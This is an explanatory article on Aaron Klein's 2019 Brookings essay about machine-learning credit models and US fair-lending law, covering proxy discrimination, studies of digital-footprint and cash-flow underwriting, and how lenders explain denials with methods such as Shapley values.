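# Aaron Klein's "Credit denial in the age of AI" and algorithmic underwriting

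## Klein's essay and the US lending law behind it

Algorithmic underwriting means using a statistical model that predicts repayment to decide whether to lend and at what price. The credit score is an old and fairly simple example. Newer models use machine learning, in which a computer searches large datasets for patterns that predict repayment instead of following a formula that a person wrote. American lenders who use either kind must obey laws against credit discrimination, the main ones dating from the 1960s and 1970s. In *Credit denial in the age of AI*, the economist Aaron Klein (2019) asked whether laws that old can govern models that learn. He focused on the ban on practices that harm one group more than others without a good business reason, and on the lender's duty to tell applicants why it turned them down.

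The Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington, published *Credit denial in the age of AI* on April 11, 2019, in "A Blueprint for the Future of AI", a series on the policy problems that new technologies raise. The essay is a short policy argument, and Klein collected no data for it. According to Brookings' profile *Aaron Klein*, he was chief economist of the Senate Banking Committee and then, from 2009 to 2012, a deputy assistant secretary at the Treasury, where he worked on the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the overhaul of financial regulation that followed the 2008 crisis. He joined Brookings in 2016 and now holds its Miriam K. Carliner Chair in Economic Studies.

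### Credit, segregation and the statutes

Klein begins with the history that explains why governments watch loans more closely than ordinary sales. "Redlining" now means refusing or restricting loans in a neighborhood because of its residents' race. Klein traces the word to maps that government mortgage providers made to segregate neighborhoods. Before computers and standard criteria, lenders also relied heavily on personal relationships, and some discriminated against racial and ethnic minorities. Yet credit also lets people without wealth buy a house or start a business, and Klein calls loans "a uniquely powerful tool to overcome discrimination". A lender can therefore do harm by using a biased model or by keeping an old method that overlooks people who would have repaid.

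Klein's essay centers on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covered only sex and marital status when Congress passed it in 1974. In the Brookings podcast episode *Will AI democratize financial services?* (2025), Klein said that marital status was included because loan officers were telling unmarried working women to come back when they had a husband. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), Congress reenacted the statute in 1976 and extended it to race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of rights under federal consumer credit law. A group defined by one of these traits is a protected class, meaning that a lender may not use the trait against an applicant. Age is a partial exception, because a statistically sound scoring system may consider it if the system treats applicants aged 62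 and over at least as well as younger ones.

Regulation B is the federal rule that implements ECOA. The Federal Reserve wrote the first version, and in 2011 the Dodd-Frank Act transferred responsibility for the rule to a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* states that ECOA applies to all credit, commercial as well as personal. Credit here means any right to put off paying a debt, which includes mortgages, credit cards, car loans, business loans and an online shop's offer to let a customer pay later. ECOA applies whether a loan officer or a scoring system makes the decision.

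The Fair Housing Act (FHA) of 1968 covers fewer kinds of loans. Its section on lending, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Discrimination in residential real estate-related transactions* (2023), prohibits discrimination by race, color, religion, sex, handicap, familial status or national origin. It applies to loans for buying, building, improving, repairing or maintaining a dwelling, and to any other loans secured by residential real estate, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's 2014 edition of the federal housing regulations. Both statutes therefore protect mortgage applicants, but only ECOA protects applicants for credit cards or ordinary car loans. Only the FHA lists disability and family status, while only ECOA lists age, marital status and public assistance.

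Klein's 2019 essay does not mention the FHA. A year later, in a follow-up for Brookings, *Reducing bias in AI-based financial services*, he listed it with ECOA and the Truth in Lending Act of 1968 as the foundation of the current rules. The omission matters more now because the FHA and ECOA have since diverged on the test that takes up much of his essay.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

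Klein describes two standards for enforcing ECOA. One, disparate treatment, means treating applicants differently because of a protected trait. Examples include demanding more paperwork from a Black applicant than from a white applicant in the same position, or telling minority customers only about subprime loans. The Federal Reserve text of the commentary gives similar examples and adds that such treatment is illegal even without a conscious intent to discriminate.

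Under the CFPB definition that Klein quoted in 2019, disparate impact occurs when a lender's neutral-looking policy has an adverse effect on members of a protected class. The policy is still lawful if it meets a legitimate business need, unless the lender could reasonably meet that need by means that cause less disparity. Lawyers call such means a less discriminatory alternative.

In a hypothetical case, a bank refuses to write mortgages below $150,000. The effect is to shut out far more Black applicants than white ones. The bank claims a business need for the minimum because every mortgage carries fixed costs and small ones lose money. If the bank could reasonably cover those costs with a modest fee on small loans and shut out fewer people, the minimum is unlawful, even though nobody at the bank considered race.

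ECOA does not explicitly contain such a test. The Federal Reserve added what it called the "effects test" to Regulation B in 1977, relying on congressional committee reports that cited *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 Supreme Court decision that established disparate impact in employment law. Regulation B stopped recognizing disparate impact on July 21, 2026, when the changes that the law firm Cooley summarized in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* took effect. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing association have sued over the changes, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the FHA in 2015 but has never ruled on whether ECOA allows them.

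### Pricing by risk

Klein writes that in a world without bias, lenders would work out how risky each borrower is and charge accordingly, which is called risk-based pricing. Suppose that money costs the lender 5 percent a year and that a borrower who defaults pays back nothing. If *p* is the predicted probability of default, the lender breaks even on a one-year loan at the interest rate *r* for which (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) = 1.05. The break-even rate is about 7.1 percent for a borrower with a 2 percent chance of default and about 16.7 percent for one with a 10 percent chance. The formula doesn't include race, but income, existing debt and credit history all go into *p*, and in the United States all of them correlate with race or sex. The average price therefore differs between groups even when the lender applies the same rule to every applicant.

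The standard example is the credit score, which condenses a person's record of borrowing and repayment into one number. The Fair Isaac Corporation, or FICO, produces the best-known version, a three-digit score calculated from the files of the credit bureaus Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. A score above 800 is excellent. The files contain mistakes. Klein said on the Brookings podcast that an unpaid phone bill belonging to another Aaron Klein had held down his score for ten years. Scores also differ by race. According to the 2020 Brookings follow-up, among people trying to buy a home, white buyers scored on average 57 points higher than Black buyers and 33 points higher than Hispanic buyers. More than one in five Black people had a score below 620, compared with one in nineteen white people.

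Lenders may still use the scores, which Klein explains by the second part of the definition: finding out who is likely to repay is clearly a legitimate business need. But a practice isn't always legal just because it predicts repayment. On the podcast, he observed that women as a group default less often than men, and that a lender who offered all women a lower rate for that reason would be breaking the law. In most states, a car insurer may charge teenage boys more than teenage girls on the same kind of evidence. Congress has barred lenders from using a protected trait itself, however well it predicts repayment, but many factors that correlate with the trait remain available, and somebody has to decide which ones.

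### What machine learning adds

Klein's main claim about technology is that it will make this line much harder to draw, because lenders will have far more factors to consider. He mentions social media profiles, the type of computer an applicant owns, and the clothes people wear and where they buy them. He writes that for almost any data about a person, "there is probably a way to integrate it into a credit model". His best evidence is a study in which a few pieces of data that online shoppers left behind, such as the device they used, predicted repayment better than a conventional credit score. He thinks each of these correlates with a protected class, and that a US bank using them would probably be breaking the law or at least operating in a legal gray area.

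Klein then makes his case mostly through questions. May a bank charge Mac owners less if they repay more often, even after accounting for income and age? Does the answer change if Mac owners are disproportionately white? Would it change again if the predictive purchases were beauty products for African American women? Klein leaves these questions open and argues that a machine could not answer them either, because the present system rests on human judgments about history. He writes that no algorithm would arrive on its own at rules that let lenders consider credit scores but not whether an applicant uses a Mac or a PC.

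That is a fair description of practice, but it is less accurate as a statement of law. In 2020 Klein went further and called FICO scores "grandfathered", without naming a statute or ruling that exempts them. But until 2026 the commentary on Regulation B left neutral factors in a credit scoring system open to challenge under the effects test, according to the CFPB's account of the old text. The same test formally applied to old and new data, so the double standard Klein complains of seems to lie in how regulators and lenders applied it.

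A lender may also discriminate without knowing it. Klein borrows an example from Lael Brainard, then a Federal Reserve governor, about a hiring algorithm that had come to reject graduates of two women's colleges. He writes that a bank would be aghast to find its credit model doing the same, but asks how it would find out. He links this risk to proxy discrimination, in which a neutral-looking variable is predictive partly because it correlates with a protected trait.

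Klein gives two reasons for requiring lenders to explain a denial. Applicants learn what to improve, and regulators and advocates can check the stated reasons for pretexts. He expects machine learning to make this duty harder to meet in two ways. Some models leave no record of why they reached a decision. Others may base a denial on something no bank would want to put in a letter. For example, divorce is a leading cause of default, and a model with access to bank records and web searches might infer, with some accuracy, that an applicant is having an affair. Klein asks whether a bank may refuse a loan on that suspicion and, if so, whether it should mail the finding to the applicant's home.

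He adds that ECOA protects marital status but may not stop a lender from acting on an expected *change* in it. Under the Regulation B commentary in the Federal Reserve text, a lender generally may not close an existing credit card or similar account because the holder's marital status has changed, unless it has evidence that the person is now unable or unwilling to repay. This does not settle Klein's case, because his applicant is new and the divorce is only a prediction.

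Klein concludes that the legal framework of the 1970s needs a "reboot". The 2020 follow-up explains better than the essay why the age of the laws should matter. Congress was responding to a shortage of credit and of standardized information, at a time when a loan officer could turn people away for not looking creditworthy. Klein argues that the problem now is too much data, in which proxies can hide, and too much credit on bad terms. American Banker's *Fair-lending laws haven’t caught up to AI*, a shortened version of the 2019 essay, says more bluntly, near the top, that the country's lending laws will have to change.

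Neither version includes a draft rule. Klein proposes no list of permitted data and no threshold for an acceptable disparity, and he leaves the new policy to regulators, courts and "eventually lawmakers". Some in the field saw less need for new laws. Schmidt and Stephens, two consultants who test lenders' models for discrimination, agreed in *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Solutions to the Problems* (2019) that machine learning makes both bias and explanation harder to handle. But they held that existing federal and state laws already apply to what the models do, and they saw a need for new legislation mainly in privacy.

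## How a credit model learns from new data and picks up proxies

Klein's concern about proxies is a statistical claim, and judging it requires knowing roughly how a model uses data on past loans to decide on a new application.

### From past loans to a decision

A lender starts with records of past loans. Each record holds what the lender knew about the borrower on the day of the application (the input variables) and whether the borrower later defaulted. A computer then searches for the formula that would have predicted those defaults best. The lender puts a new applicant's details into the formula and gets a probability of default. The lender can refuse everyone whose probability is above a cut-off, or charge more as the probability rises.

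Klein's main example comes from a study simple enough to follow through all of these steps. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) examined 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop delivered first and gave customers 14 days to pay, so each order was in effect a small loan, averaging about €320. Customers who ignored three reminders counted as having defaulted. The input variables came from the customer's "digital footprint", meaning what they reveal just by visiting a website and registering there.

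They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, which gives every variable a weight and adds the weights up. If the total is *z*, the predicted probability of default is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A shopper who clicked on an ad and ordered in the evening from a Windows desktop, with an address from the German email provider Gmx and none of the model's other signals, has a total of −4.92, which gives a probability of 0.7 percent. Using an Android phone instead adds 1.05, ordering between midnight and 6 a.m. adds 0.80, and typing one's name or address in lower case adds 0.76. Together, these changes raise the probability to 9.0 percent. Swapping the Gmx address for a Yahoo one adds another 0.75 and raises the probability to 17.4 percent. The shop did not let people pay later if their predicted default rate was above 10 percent. Its own calculation also included a credit score,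 but on these weights alone the Yahoo address would turn an acceptance into a refusal.

With machine learning, effects no longer have to add up. A random forest, for example, averages many decision trees, each of which sorts borrowers by a series of yes-or-no questions. It could count a Yahoo address heavily for people on phones and ignore it for people on desktops, even if no one had suggested that combination. Such combinations matter even in the German data. Mac users with an address from T-Online, an internet provider with affluent customers, defaulted 0.36 percent of the time, while Android users with a Yahoo address defaulted 4.30 percent of the time.

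Data on past loans, however, show repayment only for the applicants a lender accepted. The German data likewise omit customers the shop had screened out as too risky. A model therefore learns least about the kind of applicant lenders used to turn away, which is also the kind Klein hopes it will discover.

### What the digital footprint predicted

Berg and colleagues measured accuracy by the "area under the curve", or AUC. The AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen customer who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who paid, so 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect. The researchers also fitted the model on a random half of the customers and tested it on the other half, because a model can look more accurate than it is when tested on the data used to fit it.

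| Model | AUC on the data used for fitting | AUC on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score alone | 68.3% | 68.0% |
| Digital footprint alone | 69.6% | 68.8% |
| Both together | 73.6% | 72.8% |
| Footprint, customers with no credit score | 72.2% | 68.3% |

The footprint's lead over the credit score is about one point, and in the abstract of the 2020 published version, Berg and colleagues wrote only that the footprint variables "match" the score. The gain from using both is more impressive, because the two predictions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 10 percent, and each caught defaulters the other missed.

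Klein gets some details of the study wrong in his Brookings essay. He places the shoppers at Wayfair, but the retailer was a German company that the researchers compared to Wayfair. He also says that five variables outperformed the credit score, but the model used ten. Klein lists the type of computer, the type of device, the time of day, the email provider and whether the email address contains the customer's name. He leaves out how the customer reached the site, a setting that blocks tracking, numbers in the email address, the use of lower case, and a mistyped email address. A mistyped email address was the strongest warning sign in the model. Of the customers who made that mistake, 5.09 percent defaulted, compared with 0.88 percent of the rest.

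The Mac, which Klein made the center of his ethical questions, hardly mattered. Mac users defaulted 0.69 percent of the time and Windows users 0.74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Gmail and Hotmail had nearly the same weight once the model took the other variables into account, although Klein treats Gmail as the better sign. The type of phone was more informative, with a default rate of 2.53 percent for orders from Android phones and 1.80 percent for orders from iPhones.

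The study also has limits as evidence about American lending. The German credit score may draw on facts, such as gender, that Berg and colleagues note a US credit bureau may not use, so it isn't equivalent to a FICO score. The data include customers' age and gender but not their race, so although Klein may well be right that each variable correlates with some protected class, the study can't show this for race.

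### Why hiding race does not keep it out

Klein's claim that models find proxies relied on a draft by two law professors, Prince and Schwarcz. The published version, *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), separates proxy discrimination from the broader idea of disparate impact. In its example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have these variants in the family. The higher price falls mainly on Black customers, but race is probably not the reason membership predicts claims, so under the paper's definition the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genes rather than race.

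Removing the forbidden trait and its obvious substitutes from the data doesn't solve the problem, they argue. The model is built only to predict the outcome. If a trait helps with that and is missing from the data, any variable that carries some of the same information will improve the prediction. Without genetic test results or family history, a model can use viewing habits, spending or location. The insurer may never notice, because it sees only that the model works.

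Prince and Schwarcz call the use of proxies "virtually inevitable", but only when a trait holds predictive information that no permitted variable captures more directly. Their clearest case is the gene for Huntington's disease, because nothing else predicts the disease as well. Sex in car insurance is less clear-cut. Young women drive more carefully than young men, and sex has been a useful predictor because insurers lacked a good measure of careful driving, which devices that record sudden braking may now provide. In other cases, a trait is useful only because easily measured data is missing. If an employer needs tall workers but has no data on height, its model may infer sex from Netflix viewing, but once the employer adds height data, that guess is no longer useful. Prince and Schwarcz expect this last kind of proxy to become rarer as datasets grow.

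Klein's summary, that the structure of AI makes proxy discrimination "a likely possibility", omits this distinction, which matters a great deal in lending. Suppose Black applicants default more often only because they have lower incomes and smaller savings on average. Inferring race would then add little to the accuracy of a model with good data on income and savings, but it would add more to the accuracy of a model that has only the applicant's phone and email address. Adding data can therefore reduce or increase the use of proxies, depending on which data the lender adds. But Prince and Schwarcz warn that a real trait is usually predictive for several reasons at once, and that identifying those reasons in a working model is "immensely difficult".

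### The Mac example in numbers

An invented example shows how a proxy arises. A lender has made loans to two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 5 percent default and 80 percent use a Mac. In group B, 10 percent default and 40 percent use a Mac. Within each group, Mac and PC users default at the same rate.

| | Mac users | Defaults | PC users | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 40 | 200 | 10 |
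| Group B | 400 | 40 | 600 | 60 |
| Both groups | 1,200 | 80 (6.7%) | 800 | 70 (8.75%) |

A lender that doesn't record the group sees only the bottom row, in which Macs look like a sign of reliability. If it prices by risk, under the assumptions of the earlier break-even example, it charges Mac users 12.5 percent and PC users 15.1 percent. Group A then pays 13.0 percent on average and group B 14.0 percent, whereas everyone would have paid 13.5 percent if the lender had ignored the device. Pricing by device makes group B pay more and group A less, even though the lender learns nothing from the device about a borrower beyond their likely group. It also treats individuals badly, because a PC user in group A pays the higher rate despite a true risk of only 5 percent.

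When the model includes the group, the weight on the Mac falls to zero, because the default rate is 5 percent in group A and 10 percent in group B for both kinds of computer. Statisticians call the error from leaving the group out omitted variable bias. One remedy Prince and Schwarcz propose is to require models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables. Here, the lender would estimate the weights with the group included and then score everybody as if they belonged to an average group. All 2,000 people would get the same prediction, 7.5 percent.

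The German study contains a mild, real example of a proxy. A T-Online email address lowered the predicted risk, with a weight of −0.35. When Berg and colleagues added the customer's age, region and month, the weight shrank to −0.27. T-Online's customers are older as well as richer, so the address was probably partly a proxy for age. Most of the effect remained, and banning the variable would have removed the legitimate part too.

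This check is easy when each variable has one weight, but it gets harder as variables multiply. Suppose the lender in the invented case also records a second habit with the same split, 80 percent against 40, that is unrelated to the Mac within each group. People with both traits default 6.0 percent of the time, and people with neither default 9.5 percent. With more such habits, the default rates for people with all of them and people with none move toward 5 and 10 percent, the true rates of the two groups. The model can then more or less infer a person's group, even though no single habit reveals much and an auditor would change little by removing any one of them.

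A random forest has no fixed weight to monitor for each input. Using a Mac might count only for people who apply at night from certain towns, and adding the applicant's group as an input creates new combinations of inputs instead of canceling a single weight. The lender also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, which is why Prince and Schwarcz suggest the law might allow, or even require, firms to collect that information.

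### Do the new models find good borrowers?

Klein also wrote in the Brookings essay that AI could find "millions of good credit risks" whom lenders now refuse. In 2019 the CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* reported that 26 million Americans had no credit history and another 19 million had a history too thin or too old for most scoring models. For mortgage applicants who did have scores, *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that the scores predicted later defaults 7 to 9 percent less accurately, by AUC, if the applicants were minority or low-income. Less accurate scores err in both directions, so some good borrowers look like bad risks.

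In cash-flow underwriting, a lender looks at the money moving in and out of an applicant's bank account. More than 96 percent of American households have a bank or prepaid account, according to FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group. For FinRegLab's *The Use of Cash-Flow Data in Underwriting Credit* (2019), analysts from Charles River Associates examined data from six lenders and financial apps that already used such records, including Oportun, Kabbage and Petal. The data predicted repayment at all six. It also helped assess applicants with no credit history and separate better from worse risks among people with similar credit scores.

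The result most relevant to the proxy problem is that, within protected groups, the cash-flow models predicted "at least as well as" traditional scores, according to a passage that Prism Data's *Cash Flow Underwriting and Compliance* quotes from the report. Prism sells one of the scores in the study, so it had reason to choose the passage. But checking prediction within groups is a good test for proxies. The Mac in the invented example would fail it completely, because it has no predictive value within either group. A variable that passes must give the lender some information about the individual. It may still lead to more refusals in one group than in another if the groups' finances differ.

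Upstart, an online lender, produced the best-known figures from an actual business. Its model adds education and employment history to the usual credit data and uses machine learning. In 2017 the CFPB gave Upstart a "no-action letter", which said the agency did not plan to act against the company under ECOA over the model it had described. In return, Upstart had to compare its results with those of a hypothetical model that used only traditional data and methods. According to highlights the CFPB published in August 2019, Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants, at interest rates 16 percent lower on average. Approvals rose by 23 to 29 percent in every racial, ethnic and sex group the company tested, and about doubled for people with FICO scores from 620 to 660.

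The company ran these tests itself, and the CFPB did not repeat them. The figures also combine the effects of the new data and the new method, so they can't show which produced the gains. Among applicants earning less than $50,000, approvals rose by only 13 percent, about half the overall gain. Similar percentage gains can also widen the gap between groups. If a lender approves 40 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, and both rates rise by a quarter, the new rates are 50 and 25 percent, and the gap grows from 20 points to 25. Upstart reported no disparities that called for further analysis under its compliance plan, but this result compares its model with the traditional one and doesn't show that groups fared equally.

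In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of the method by predicting default on US mortgages from the same kinds of facts, such as income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house, first with logistic regression and then with machine learning. Neither model used race as an input. In a VoxEU summary of their 2018 draft, which covered about 10 million loans made from 2009 to 2013, they reported that the machine-learning model, a random forest, rated about 65 percent of white and Asian borrowers and about 50 percent of Black and Hispanic borrowers as less risky than logistic regression had.

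That gap looks like the effect of a proxy, so the researchers tested whether it was. They added the borrower's race to the simple model and measured how much its accuracy improved, then switched to the random forest and measured the further gain. If the gain from machine learning had come mainly from inferring race, the first step should have produced most of the total improvement, but it produced less than 10 percent. Each step's share depends somewhat on the order of the steps, and the figure comes from a draft four years older than the published paper, but it suggests that most of the gain came from the model's flexibility.

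A more flexible model can hurt a group even without a proxy for membership in it. In slides on the paper, Fuster and colleagues draw default risk as a curve that bends upward at both ends, and the old model approximates it with a straight line. Replacing the line with the curve raises the predicted risk of people at the extremes and lowers it for those in the middle. If a group's members are more spread out, more of them are at the extremes and get a higher predicted risk. This is a problem for Klein's framing, because the unequal effect would remain even if a lender removed every proxy for race from such a model.

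Their simulation of how lenders would respond gave mixed support for Klein's hope. Machine learning helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages, but it had unequal effects on the interest rates of those who got them. A study of only approvals or only interest rates would have missed one of these effects.

Later work is more encouraging about accuracy. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, tested a machine-learning model against a widely used credit score and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers, mainly because it handled poor-quality data better, and these groups rose in the ranking as a result. This doesn't contradict the mortgage study, because Fuster and colleagues examined the effect of replacing one statistical method with another on the same mortgage data,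 while Albanesi and Vamossy compared a commercial score with a better model.

FinRegLab (2025) compared credit models, varying both the method and the data. It found that machine learning and cash-flow data can each significantly improve predictions and let lenders approve more consumers without taking on more default risk. This supports the first half of Klein's hope, that lenders have been refusing people who would repay. However, the result is for consumers as a whole, and the mortgage study also found a gain in overall accuracy alongside a 15-point difference in which borrowers benefited.

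## How a lender explains a denial made by a model

American lenders must explain a denial whatever method they used to reach it, and Klein expects machine learning to make that harder.

### What the letter must contain

Under ECOA and Regulation B, a lender must give an adverse action notice when it refuses an application, closes an existing account, refuses to raise a credit limit or changes a customer's terms for the worse. CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to send the notice. The notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. An applicant who is told only how to get the reasons has 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer.

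The lender must give specific reasons, and they must be the principal ones. It can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or scored too low. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official interpretations, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help, so four is the usual maximum. The lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd, and the official example of an odd reason is "age of automobile".

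The duty has gaps, however. A lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can cite "length of residence" without saying whether the stay was too long or too short. And someone who asks for a loan at 10 percent and accepts a counteroffer at 15 percent gets no statement of reasons under this rule, so much of the risk-based pricing that worries Klein happens without one.

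Klein's two purposes for the duty to explain a denial, helping applicants improve and exposing discrimination, resemble what Congress intended in 1976. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes a Senate report that adds another purpose, letting applicants correct a lender's mistakes. A good letter would reveal a mistake like the other Aaron Klein's unpaid phone bill. Courts have added that lenders are less likely to discriminate if they know they must explain their decisions.

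A single letter is weak evidence of discrimination, though, because it gives only one person's reasons. To find a pattern, somebody has to compare many letters and know which group each applicant belongs to. A truthful letter can also conceal a proxy. In the earlier Mac example, the lender would correctly list "type of computer", but nobody would learn from the letter that the computer mattered only because it was correlated with the applicant's group.

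### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Klein writes that some algorithms reach decisions "without leaving a trail as to why". This is rarely literally true, because a lender can keep the model and the application and repeat every step of the calculation. But those steps don't give the lender a short list of reasons for the denial. The list is easy to produce from a logistic regression, where each input has its own weight, but a random forest has no such weights to compare.

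Many lenders use Shapley values to explain a model's denials. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. In a credit model, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction. Software fills in the applicant's details one at a time, uses values from a comparison group for the rest, and records how far each new detail moves the prediction. The order affects the result, so the software averages over all possible orders.

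Take an invented applicant who uses most of the limit on her credit cards and has a short credit history.

| Details filled in | Predicted chance of repayment |
|---|---|
| None (the average) | 80% |
| High card use | 70% |
| Short history | 76% |
| Both | 60% |

Card use lowers the prediction by 10 points, from 80 to 70, if it comes first, and by 16, from 76 to 60, if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average, −13 points. Short history lowers the prediction by 4 points if it comes first and by 10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −7. The two values add up to the full 20-point drop, and the lender lists card use as the main reason.

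With two inputs there are four combinations to calculate, but with 20 there are more than a million. A fast method can calculate the exact values for decision trees. For many other models, the software estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

Shapley values resemble a method that the official interpretations describe for traditional scorecards, which award points for each factor. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of a comparison group, and gives the largest shortfalls as the reasons for the denial. When a model simply adds up its inputs, an input's Shapley value equals this shortfall. Shapley values extend the comparison to models in which the inputs interact.

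### How the ranking can change

Under Regulation B's interpretations, a lender can identify the reasons for a denial by comparing the applicant's scores with those of all applicants, or with those of only the applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same person.

| Comparison group | Average for card use | Average for history | Applicant's shortfalls | Main reason |
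|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50 | 25 | 30 and 15 | Card use |
| Applicants who barely passed | 30 | 28 | 10 and 18 | History |

In this example, people who barely passed also tend to use their cards heavily, but their long credit histories make up for it. Both answers are correct, and the lender may use either. The interpretations also allow any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of one of these two, which is a loose standard when the two can give different answers.

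Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose the lender in the Shapley example replaces card use with two inputs, this month's use and last month's, which are nearly always the same and each have half the effect. Each now gets 6.5 of the 13 points, so short history, still at 7, becomes the main reason, even though neither the applicant nor her prediction has changed. The lender can prevent this by grouping related inputs before it ranks them, but it has to decide which inputs belong together.

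The lender must also choose how to fill in the missing details. If it draws them at random from the whole comparison group, it creates implausible people, such as a 20-year-old with a 25-year-old credit card, and the explanation depends partly on what the model predicts for them. If it draws only from people who resemble the applicant on the details already filled in, the explanation can attribute part of the score to an input the model ignores, because that input carries information about one the model uses. The second method is legally risky because Regulation B's interpretations allow only reasons the system actually scored.

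Even a correct ranking of the reasons for a denial shows what affected the model's score, not what causes default. An old car may lower a score without making anybody miss a payment. Applicants also can't always change the factors given as reasons. An applicant can pay down a card, but she can only wait for her credit history to lengthen.

The shares don't predict the effect of a change, either. An applicant who read the −13 as the effect of high card use might expect that cutting her use to a typical level would raise her prediction from 60 to 73 percent. In the table, it rises to 76 percent. If the lender's cut-off is 75 percent, she would pass, but she would expect to fail based on the Shapley value. To serve Klein's first purpose well, a lender would have to rerun the model with the changed details and tell her the result, which Regulation B doesn't require.

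### Testing the explanations

In its 2022 circular, which it has since withdrawn, the CFPB said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so means it can't give specific and accurate reasons for a denial, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defense. In a footnote, the CFPB added that techniques for explaining a model after the fact produce approximations, and that the lender must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models.

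FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tried such checks in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, first published in 2022. They tested commercial and open-source tools on credit models ranging from simple to complex. Some tools reliably identified inputs that drove individual denials, even in complex models, but quality varied and no tool did best on every test. This was good evidence that denials made by machine learning models can be explained, but a lender couldn't assume that a tool it bought would produce accurate letters.

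*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, Shapley-based methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how the model would respond to a changed input. The theorem doesn't show that the methods do this badly on a typical credit model, but it means a lender can't rely on Shapley values to advise applicants without testing them on the model in question.

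In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had directed lenders to test and validate how they choose the principal reasons for a denial. That July, Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest, partly over its denial notices.

### When the true reason is intrusive

Klein also sees a problem when the bank can explain the denial, because it might have to tell an applicant that its model inferred an affair from bank records and web searches.

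A cruder version of this reached the courts eleven years before Klein's essay. The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2008), sued the credit card company CompuCredit, alleging that it had cut customers' credit limits using an undisclosed "behavioral" scoring model. According to the complaint, the model penalized cash advances and payments to certain businesses, including marriage counselors, personal counselors, bars, pawnshops, massage parlors and tire repair shops. CompuCredit also allegedly lowered some customers' limits below what they already owed, then charged them a fee for exceeding the limit. The FTC (2008) announced a settlement that December, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

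In its complaint about the model, the commission alleged that CompuCredit deceived consumers by advertising a credit line without properly disclosing that ordinary purchases could shrink it. Whether a lender may penalize a visit to a marriage counselor at all is a separate question. Klein's example similarly combines the questions of whether the bank may use the inference, whether it must disclose it, and whether the protection of marital status applies.

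The notice rule doesn't determine which factors a lender may use. According to a footnote in the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender can disclose a factor accurately and still break the law by using it. ECOA doesn't list infidelity among its protected traits, so an applicant would need another objection, for example that the bank obtained the data unlawfully or deliberately used the prediction as a substitute for a protected trait.

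The rule on disclosure is clearer. If the prediction was a principal reason for its decision, the bank must disclose it, even if doing so is embarrassing. The 2023 circular, which has also been withdrawn, was strict about euphemisms. Under it, a lender that refused someone because of their profession probably couldn't give the reason as "insufficient projected income". A lender that cut a credit line because of where a customer shopped probably couldn't just write "purchasing history" and would have to give details such as the type of establishment or goods.

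The reasons the bank would have to give depend on how it built the model. If one program calculates a probability of infidelity and passes it to the credit model as an input, that probability is a factor the system scored, and the bank would have to send the letter Klein describes. If the credit model uses hotel payments and search terms directly, it may never calculate anything labeled "affair". The letter would then list the payments and searches, although a spouse who opened it might well infer an affair.

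The bank wouldn't have to mail the finding unprompted, although Klein's example suggests it would. It could send a notice of the right to ask for reasons, give them orally if asked, and put them in writing only if the applicant requested it. This protects someone who applies alone. But for a joint application, the CFPB text requires notice to only one applicant, who must be the primary applicant if there obviously is one. In Klein's example, that could be the other spouse.

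Marital status is the hardest of the three questions. Regulation B defines it as being unmarried, married or separated under state law. A suspected affair or possible future divorce is none of these, so Klein has reason to doubt that the protection applies. But the bank in his example cares about affairs because they can end marriages. If it refuses a married applicant over hotel bills and searches that it would overlook in a single applicant, it is treating the two differently because one is married, which looks like ordinary disparate treatment. The argument is weaker if the model penalizes the same behavior in everyone and has no information about who is married.

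### What remains of the rules

Neither CFPB circular is in force. The agency withdrew both on May 12, 2025, in a Federal Register (2025) notice that covered 67 guidance documents. It called the withdrawals "not necessarily final" but said it would not rely on the documents during its review. It gave general reasons, such as reducing compliance burdens and enforcement, and the notice contains no specific criticism of either circular's reading of ECOA.

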